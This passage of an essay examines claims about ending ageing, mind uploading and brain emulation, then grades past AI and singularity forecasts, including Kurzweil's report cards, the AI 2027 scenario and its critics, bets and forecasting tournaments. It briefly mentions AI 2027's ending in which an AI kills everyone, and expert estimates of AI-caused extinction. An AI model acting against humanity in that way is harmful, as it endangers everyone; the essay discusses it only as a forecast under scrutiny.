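Gains in life expectancy have also been slowing. S. Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health, led a study of the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries with very long-lived populations. It found that the average gain fell from about two and a half years per decade in 1990 to one and a half in the 2010s, according to ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says*. Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 are expected to reach 100, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*.

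Life expectancy is getting harder to raise because so few people now die young. Death rates from all causes would have to fall by about 20% to raise women's life expectancy from 88 to 89, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, a report on the study. The fastest gains came from preventing child deaths, and rich countries cannot repeat them. Even between 1900 and 1938, each year's newborns could expect to live only about five and a half months longer than the previous year's, according to the La Follette School of Public Affairs' *New research reveals longevity gains slowing, life expectancy of 100 unlikely*.

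These figures are strong evidence that existing trends will not lead to escape velocity, but much weaker evidence against a breakthrough. De Grey complained that Olshansky's paper called radical life extension "implausible" without giving any reason to rule out new kinds of medicine. Olshansky describes the limit as "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" in the University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, and hopes that research on ageing will break through it. The biologist Steven Austad bet him in 2000 that someone already alive would live to 150. Austad says they agreed from the start that this would take a breakthrough against ageing, so they disagree about how likely one is.

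A superintelligence might well find better treatments, but testing them could take a long time. Directly testing whether a treatment keeps 60-year-olds alive for another 30 years takes 30 years. Mice age faster, but Olshansky told CNN, in *Most of today's children are unlikely to live to 100, study says*, that there is no evidence that a treatment which doubles a mouse's lifespan would do the same for people. De Grey likewise expects drugs that imitate a low-calorie diet to extend human lives by a smaller proportion than mouse lives. An AI might discover a blood test that reliably predicted long-term survival, but without one, faster thinking would not shorten the trials.

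### Would the upload be you?

Chalmers describes two main methods of uploading. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, slice it, record its neurons and connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn to imitate individual neurons and then replace them one at a time. Either method could fail to preserve the person, because the upload might not be conscious, or might be conscious but a different person.

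Biological theories hold that only living things can be conscious. Chalmers favours functionalism, which holds that any system with the right causal organisation can be. His main argument is about gradual uploading, in which devices replace a patient's neurons one by one. Suppose each device does exactly what the old neuron did, so that the patient behaves as she always has and never reports a difference. If she ends up without consciousness, it must have either vanished suddenly or faded. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or an even smaller part, must have eliminated it, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely. If it faded, she might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that she saw in colour. He finds this implausible too, and concludes that her consciousness would most probably remain.

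The argument's weakness is that nobody could check its conclusion. Because the devices copy the neurons perfectly, the patient would say that nothing had changed whether or not she was still conscious. Chalmers predicts that most people will accept uploads as conscious once their friends and relatives have had parts of their brains replaced. He may be right, but their acceptance would not be evidence that uploads are conscious. Critics can also point out that a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Chalmers agrees, but thinks that consciousness, unlike wetness, depends only on how a system is organised.

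He is less sure about personal identity and gives an argument on each side. Suppose a scan creates a digital copy of Dave and leaves his brain unharmed. The man still seems to be Dave, and the copy seems to be someone new. But then it is hard to see why destroying the man's brain would turn the copy into Dave. Now suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single operation seems to kill him, so he seems to survive as a fully artificial system. If he does, it is hard to see why doing the same thing much faster would kill him.

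The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object that destructive uploading could move a person from Australia to the United States without the person passing through anywhere in between, which objects do not do. Chalmers replies that a university can move this way by decree. His example shows that some objects can, but a university's location is partly a matter of official agreement, and a person's survival may not be. Another philosopher, Barry Dainton, thinks people survive only if their stream of consciousness continues or could have continued. On his view, gradual uploading preserves a person and destructive uploading does not.

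Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before undergoing the destructive kind. He also has some sympathy for the view that there is no deep fact about who survives, only connections between earlier and later selves that people care about. Other philosophers are divided, and better scanners could not settle their disagreement. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% leaned towards the view that people would survive a teleporter that rebuilt them from new matter, and 31% towards the view that they would die.

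### Brain emulation in 2026

Uploading requires emulation, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from simulation. Emulation reproduces the causes at work inside a brain, while simulation only has to match its outputs. For example, a language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one.

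In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its virtual fly walks, cleans its head and turns towards the smell of food. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, explains how much of such a model comes from a real fly. Researchers had mapped the 139,255 neurons of a female fly's brain and about 50 million connections between them. A 2024 model took from this map only which neurons connect and at how many points. Separate software estimated the chemical signals from images, and every neuron received the same firing threshold because nobody can measure each one. The model correctly predicted some, but not all, effects of activating particular neurons in living flies. This is progress, but the model probably preserves little of what that particular fly had learned.

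Computers can already run much larger models, such as the simulation of a mouse's cortex with nearly ten million neurons described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the lack of data a more basic limit than hardware. No method has yet recorded every signal from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Stanford researchers plan to spend five years collecting data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). If the twin only learned to match the recordings, it would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

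Brain mapping is quickly getting cheaper. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that newer methods could map a mouse's 70 million neurons for $100 million, or about $1.40 each. At that price, a human map would cost around $120 billion. The essay, written after a year of research, predicts that a human brain will run on a computer within a few decades.

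### "A superintelligence would solve it"

Proponents can answer that a superintelligence would overcome the remaining obstacles. This inference is fair when we know a solution exists and mainly lack the thought or labour to reach it. For example, people can slowly trace neurons through brain images, and AI already does much of this work faster. A superintelligence could very likely do it better still.

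The inference is much weaker when the obstacle is missing information. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence might reconstruct a dead person from recordings, writings and medical scans. But if two different minds could have left the same records, even a superintelligence could not tell from those records which one did. Zanichelli and colleagues make this point about diaries, which contain far too little information to determine the writer's brain state. On questions of consciousness and identity, a superintelligence might produce better arguments than any philosopher has, but people would still have no experiment to test them.

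Saying that a superintelligence would solve the problem can also make a prediction untestable. A believer can take a fast rise in life expectancy as a sign that escape velocity is near, and respond to a slow rise by saying that superintelligence will speed it up. If a very capable AI then fails to stop ageing, the believer can say that it was not really superintelligent. That reply changes the definition, because a system can be far better than the best humans without being able to do everything, just as a perfect chess player can still lose from a hopeless position.

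De Grey's forecast was easier to test because he named a result that should come first. Researchers would triple the remaining lifespan of mice from a long-lived strain, starting treatment when the mice had reached two-thirds of their normal lifespan. If the mice normally lived for three years, treatment would begin at two and they would live to five. He thought this very likely within ten years, given funding of perhaps $100 million a year. People who expect AI to cure ageing could likewise state how far death rates at ages 75–84 should have fallen ten years after AI takes over medical research.

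### Possible futures and present facts

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticises a habit he calls "if and then", in which people forget the "if" and treat a possible future as a present fact. *Against nanoethics*, a post by the physicist Richard Jones on Soft Machines, gives an example. People begin by supposing that a powerful form of nanotechnology is possible, and end by insisting that we must prepare our economies for global abundance. Nordmann thinks this habit makes untested technologies seem inevitable and wastes moral attention that current technologies need.

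In the table, successful uploading requires five steps after superintelligence. Someone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance, and each further step a 70% chance if the earlier ones succeed, should give successful uploading a chance of only about 8%. But a discussion that starts with "once we have superintelligence" can make uploading sound almost certain.

Roache (2008), in *Ethics, speculation, and values*, replies that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, scientific progress would lack ethical guidance and some of our most important ethical projects would be impossible. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can raise questions and reveal values that people would otherwise miss. Both replies rightly defend reasoning about what would follow if a scenario happened, but neither justifies assuming that it will happen. As Chalmers points out, people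 can already pay to have their brains preserved, so they have to decide now whether they would want someone to upload them. They can think this through carefully and still consider it unlikely that anyone ever will.

### One view or several?

The four predictions are separate from the singularity hypothesis. De Grey's argument relies on repairing the body and never mentions AI, so ageing could end without a singularity. Brain emulation could come before a singularity and help cause it, since Chalmers uses emulation as his main argument that human-level AI is possible. People might also build a superintelligence and still age, because the biology proved too difficult or the superintelligence's owners had other priorities.

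The predictions are still connected, because superintelligence would make every technical step more likely, and a superintelligence hostile to people could prevent all four outcomes. Someone who comes to accept the singularity hypothesis therefore has reason to think each prediction more likely. She should raise her estimate more for new medicines, where research ability is a large part of what is missing, than for personal survival as software, where even perfect technology would not resolve the main disagreement.

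## How have past predictions fared, and how do proponents check their own claims?

People have been predicting superhuman machines for more than sixty years, so some of their dates have passed. Good guessed that an explosion in science would come in 1978 and thought an ultraintelligent machine likely by 2000, but neither happened. Von Foerster predicted that the human population would become infinite in November 2026, and it did not. Later forecasters made many more predictions, with more mixed results.

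Vinge's 1993 essay made two forecasts. The first was that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. The second was that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Nobody had created a superhuman intelligence by 2023, but the first forecast is almost impossible to check if "the means" can include the neural networks and data centres that companies already had, from which one might later come. The second is a better test because it gives dates for the arrival itself. No superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005, though few people in 1993 expected one that soon. If none exists by the start of 2031, the second forecast will have failed.

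### Kurzweil's report cards

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 of his predictions for 2009. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong, and claimed a success rate of 86%.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, wanted other people to grade Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009, so he split them into 172 statements. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports how nine volunteers from online forums graded them, as did a second group on Youtopia, a volunteering website. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers for the 2019 forecasts, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as percentages.

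| Graders | Forecasts for | Statements | Assessments | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 531 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 204 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 3,078 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The companion post *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* sets out the rules. The volunteers allowed the 2009 predictions two extra years and did not mark a prediction down for being trivial, but they gave ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt. A prediction counted only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have used it to gain an advantage over someone who did not.

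That last rule explains much of the gap, because Kurzweil often interpreted his predictions after the fact in ways that would hardly have occurred to a reader in 1999. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct partly because people carried music players in their shirt pockets. He marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. To get close to the dozen computers he expected people to have on and around their bodies, he included the printer on the desk and counted some devices as several computers.

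Some of his complaints about critics are fair. He predicted that displays projecting images onto the eye would exist, not that they would be common, and they did exist. He also argues that an error of a few years matters little when his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. If a computer passes the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029, he will lose a bet, but he thinks his vision will still be "essentially correct".

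This is reasonable for a forecast about the direction of technology, but he should have decided in advance how much error to allow. He had predicted that a supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. The fastest machine in late 2010 reached about an eighth of that speed. If computing power doubles every year, as he believes, an eightfold shortfall is a three-year delay. That is a small error for a date such as 2045 but a large one for a ten-year forecast.

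The way graders divide a text also affects the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil scored 50% on a passage whose only surprising claim had failed. One reader of Armstrong's results, who required every part of a prediction to be right, would have given Kurzweil only 10–20%. Another reader suggested showing some graders each prediction and others its opposite. If the two success rates totaled well over 100%, the wording would be too vague to test.

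The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp of *Forbes* reached a similar verdict, finding most of the predictions for 2009 wrong. One was that faster computers would have brought continued economic expansion, but the economy was in a severe recession that year.

It is hard to say what counts as a good score. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu gives the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and finds the predictions of John Naisbitt, another futurist, too vague to score. The State of AI Report, which publishes forecasts for the coming year, counts 33 full hits out of 69, or 48%. The graders used different standards, but Kurzweil's 42% on ten-year forecasts is respectable beside these scores. Armstrong judged Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very bad at assessing himself.

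The forecasts for 2019 did worse. The volunteers unanimously judged five of them false, all concerning virtual reality or simulated touch. Computing had become much cheaper by 2019, roughly as Kurzweil's curves implied, but people were not holding their meetings as three-dimensional projections. The price of computing does not determine what companies can build or what customers will want. Kurzweil's date of 2045 also relies on inferring a change in human life from a price curve, so this record is a reason to distrust it.

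Kurzweil's forecasts about language have held up much better. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 going to charity. Three judges would each interview every candidate for two hours. The bet is still open, but Kurzweil's prediction looks far stronger than it did in 2002.

### Always twenty years away

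One forecaster's record is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years from the time of writing, regardless of the decade. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions resembled those of non-experts and of earlier forecasters whose predicted dates had already passed. The study did not support the popular theory that forecasters predict human-level AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

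Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results, because expert judgement tends to be good when people get quick feedback, as weather forecasters do, and nobody had ever seen a human-level AI arrive. They also separated predictions of dates from conditional claims. Hanson's 1994 prediction that cheap, easily copied AI would cause mass unemployment has no date, so nobody can score it until such an AI exists.

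The habit of saying "twenty years" is good evidence that the predicted dates contained little information, but poor evidence that AI is far away, since uninformative dates can't show whether it is near or far. The study also predates newer forecasts that have deadlines only a few years off and many intermediate steps that people can check.

### AI 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates its coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. The AI kills everyone in one of the scenario's two endings.

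Kokotajlo's earlier record helped AI 2027 find readers. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that someone who missed the date on Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 might take it for a slightly garbled history. Alexander co-wrote AI 2027, so his opinion is not independent.

A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong as a whole. If it contains twenty independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance of all twenty coming true is about 1%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a prize-winning forecaster who co-wrote the scenario, says that vague forecasts are more likely to be true but that specific ones are valuable even when unlikely. The AI Futures Project therefore measures how fast events are unfolding compared with the scenario. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the pace at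 about 65% of the forecast. The last row of the table comes from the project's August update.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
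| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |

In the scenario, the rise to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 51, in mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power to slow, so they moved both dates back by another year or so.

The grade depended partly on how the authors averaged the results and which version of their forecast they used for comparison. Seven of the fifteen measured predictions concerned computing power, where the forecast had done well. Averaging all fifteen would have given 75%, but the authors averaged by category, which lowered their score. They also admitted that a graph they had published contained an error. The length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but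 at 104% of the pace predicted by the model the graph was supposed to show.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the project's estimate to 70–90% in August 2026. By then the project had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which were among its worst misses. Removing them makes the two estimates hard to compare, although old predictions do become less useful for judging the current pace. The project's largest error was about how prominent AI would be in a public opinion survey. Its team wondered whether they had chosen a bad measure, which may be true, but Kurzweil has used similar reasoning about his own missed predictions.

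The authors' own expected dates moved a long way in both directions:

| Date of forecast | What they expected |
|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Fully automated coding in the early 2030s, superintelligence around 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's middle estimate for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | All of them expect an AI better than the best human research team in 2027 |

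The first row comes from tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*. The second comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the third from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic prompted the November change. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, AI's speedup of research is already five months ahead of their scenario. A date that moves by years because of a single report was much less certain than it looked, even though forecasters should respond to new evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but still puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

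### The argument over the model

The dates in AI 2027 came with a mathematical model, and the strongest criticism of it came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal objects most to the curve for METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete. AI 2027 gave about a 40% chance to a curve that starts at 15 minutes and doubles after 4.5 months, with each later doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The intervals 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … add up to 45 months, so on this curve the time horizon becomes infinite early in 2029, whatever its starting value.

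This is the same kind of curve as the four-year hyperbola, but with gentler steps. When one user of the model changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for an AI that outperforms human coders was still 2026, although the middle estimate moved to 2035. The model's "exponential" alternative also grew faster than exponentially, because it included a separate speed-up from AI's help with research.

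The data could not justify the choice of curve. METR had only eleven data points, and titotal found two formulas that fitted them about equally well, one giving an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The presentation was also wrong in two places. The authors said they had fitted a curve to scores on a research test, but the simulation used their own guesses, and a widely shared graph did not come from the model.

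Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of these points, withdrew one of their arguments and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but they did not accept the critique's main conclusion. In their view, leaving out a factor because nobody has measured it is also a guess, and usually a worse one. They called their model the best available and said that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* adds that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit to past data.

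Other readers debated whether a bad model is better than none. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts many of titotal's objections but defends using flawed models. Opponents of that view cited the economist Paul Samuelson, who wrongly predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. The answer depends on how people use a model. This one was useful for explaining why its authors believed what they did, since titotal could find the faults only because they had published the code. But it was weak support for a particular year, because the result came mostly from a curve they had chosen by judgement.

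Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with records of real work inside AI companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of tasks that models could complete at that success rate more than a hundredfold. *AI 2027* had warned that models would do worse on real work than on tests, but a gap this large is a serious problem for any forecast that relies on the time horizon.

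By August the authors had made coding speed-up their preferred measure. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubles coding speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive around May 2028. If the doubling time were ten months, it would arrive in early 2030. This method avoids Naam's objection, but it relies partly on employees' survey estimates of their own speed, which are among the weakest evidence about AI research.

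The revised model also includes the time needed to train each new system, which makes very fast take-offs less likely. Ord's work on generation time suggests that including it is essential. The forecasts now apply only if development goes as fast as is technically possible, which makes them harder to test. If 2027 passes uneventfully, the authors and their critics may disagree about whether companies or governments had held AI back. They could avoid this by naming in advance the measures that would count as a slowdown.

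### The sceptics' record

Critics of the singularity hypothesis have made fewer dated forecasts, so fewer of their predictions can be proven wrong. Anyone who has predicted every year since 1962 that the singularity would not happen that year has always been right, but that record is almost no evidence about next year.

Sceptics and professional forecasters have often underestimated AI progress when they made specific predictions. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took nineteen. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year. In 2021 forecasters working for the AI researcher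 Jacob Steinhardt expected AI to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but the score reached 50%.

These misses are good evidence against arguments that rely on a list of things machines will never do. But they provide little support for an intelligence explosion, because steady progress by human researchers could also have produced all of these results.

A forecast about acceleration is more relevant. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. Lifland and colleagues derive a speed-up of about 1.7-fold from METR's estimates for Anthropic. This miss favours a stronger feedback loop, but only to the extent that METR's estimate is right. Greenblatt is also far from a sceptic about the dangers of AI.

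Other sceptical judgements have proved accurate. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examine five influential claims about AI. They found that one of these, the attack on the field that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began in the 1960s, was strikingly accurate about the limits of the methods of its time. Forecasters can also be too optimistic about one measure and too pessimistic about another in the same year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose participants expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. The result was 81%, but they underestimated the AI companies' revenues by about half.

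Among the sceptics, the roboticist Rodney Brooks sets the best example of checking one's own predictions. In 2018 he published dated predictions that run to 2050, and he grades them every New Year's Day, beginning with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). He predicted that no driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would operate in a major American city before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo opened such a service to the public in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks can argue that the points are not "arbitrary", since the cars do not stop everywhere, but critics reject this kind of defence when Kurzweil uses it.

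### Debates inside the community

Some of the best criticism of the hypothesis has come from people close to its supporters. In the 1998 debate on the Extropians' mailing list, Hanson's objections led Yudkowsky to concede that his hyperbola only served to introduce the idea of feedback. Chalmers still used the hyperbola as an argument twelve years later, so the concession had not been enough to correct the idea.

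Hanson and Yudkowsky argued again in 2008, at much greater length. Yudkowsky thought a small team with the right insights might get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected many competing groups, slow accumulation of knowledge, and copies of human brains before other human-level AI. Events have gone partly against both. The leading companies employ thousands of people and are only months apart, which fits Hanson's view. But nobody has emulated a human brain, as he expected would happen first. A single method, training large neural networks, has instead worked for a huge range of tasks, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on general methods. Neither gave probabilities for specific outcomes, so each can still claim he was closer to right.

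In 2012, Karnofsky explained on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded, why he would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute. He thought the institute had neglected the possibility of AI that works as a tool, answering questions without pursuing its own goals. He also saw few impressive endorsements and few ways for the institute to discover its own mistakes. Readers voted the post one of the most popular in the forum's history. The institute's director accepted much of the criticism of how it was run, while Yudkowsky replied that a powerful tool could be dangerous too. Karnofsky later came to see AI risk as a priority, and Open Philanthropy began funding the institute's successor in 2016.

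Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, reviewed the classic arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky in talks and interviews between 2018 and 2020. He objected that these arguments often involve an AI leaping from modest to overwhelming ability, which would leave people no chance to learn from weaker systems. He also argued that we can infer little about the goals an AI will have from the huge number of dangerous goals it could have, because engineers shape a system's goals and abilities together. Garfinkel still supported work on AI safety. Defenders replied, correctly, that newer arguments did not depend on a sudden leap. But Garfinkel was surprised by how little detailed scrutiny the older ones had received while people were choosing careers because of them.

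### Bets and tournaments

Bets force people to make specific predictions. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, gave probabilities that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano said 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by about two to one. Both had thought the event unlikely, so the result is only modest evidence for his view.

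The economist Bryan Caplan bet Yudkowsky that AI would not end the world by 2030. Caplan paid his $100 in advance, because nobody could collect after the end of the world. If he wins, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. The bet shows that both are willing to be held to their predictions, but the sums are too small to reveal much about how confident either one is.

Calibration is a broader test: a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance happen. Many people in these communities practise on elections and everyday events, which provide hundreds of results. An intelligence explosion would provide at most one, and forecasting elections well does not show that someone understands the returns to AI research.

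In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to test whether argument brings people's forecasts closer together. The participants included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who spent months exchanging reasons and could win prizes for persuasive ones. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The gap between the two groups had barely narrowed. A smaller project by the institute, which examined why the two sides disagreed, also left their estimates far apart.

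The institute later scored the tournament's short-term questions. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts in 2030. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters more so, which is a reason to trust low estimates of progress less. But more accurate forecasters did not hold clearly different views about extinction, so the results leave the larger dispute open.

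### How much the checking is worth

Forecasters in this field publish their mistakes more readily than people in most fields do. The AI 2027 team released its code, paid a critic and published unflattering grades of its own predictions. But most of these checks depend on the forecasters' own choices, including which predictions to grade and which criticisms to accept.

Agreement within the community is also weaker evidence than it appears. In August, Kokotajlo found it striking that three methods of forecasting automated coding gave nearly the same date "independently". But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledged that they might unconsciously have favoured values that confirmed their views. He had also lengthened one estimate partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Deferring to people with good records is sensible, but if forecasters do it often enough,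 several forecasts may reflect only one person's judgement.

Self-selection adds to the problem. People who find the idea of an intelligence explosion absurd seldom spend years studying it, so most specialists are people who took it seriously from the start. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community in which Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board. Selection also affects the sceptics, since a writer known for doubting AI would lose readers by changing his mind.

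Much of this work appears on blogs and forums without formal peer review. Journals are too slow for forecasts that expire within two years, and few referees would have examined the code behind AI 2027 as closely as titotal did. Hundreds of people read AI 2027 before publication, but they did not catch the faults titotal found, and almost a million people had visited the scenario's website before the critique appeared. A paid outside reviewer could have done the same work before publication.

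Several participants have a financial interest in being believed. IEEE Spectrum reported that Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, charged $15,000 for a nine-day course, and that his enterprises relied on the credibility of his predictions. One member of the AI Futures Project's team works for a venture firm that invested early in Anthropic. METR depends on the companies it assesses for access, which Mother Jones contrasts with the legally required independence of bank examiners. Kokotajlo, however, acted against his financial interest when he left OpenAI. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. A forecaster's financial interest is a reason to have someone else grade the forecast, though it does not make the forecast false.

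*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an influential 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of his main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one as clearly wrong, his expectation that freely available models would fade. It also lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict, so that readers can later check both the predictions and the grades.
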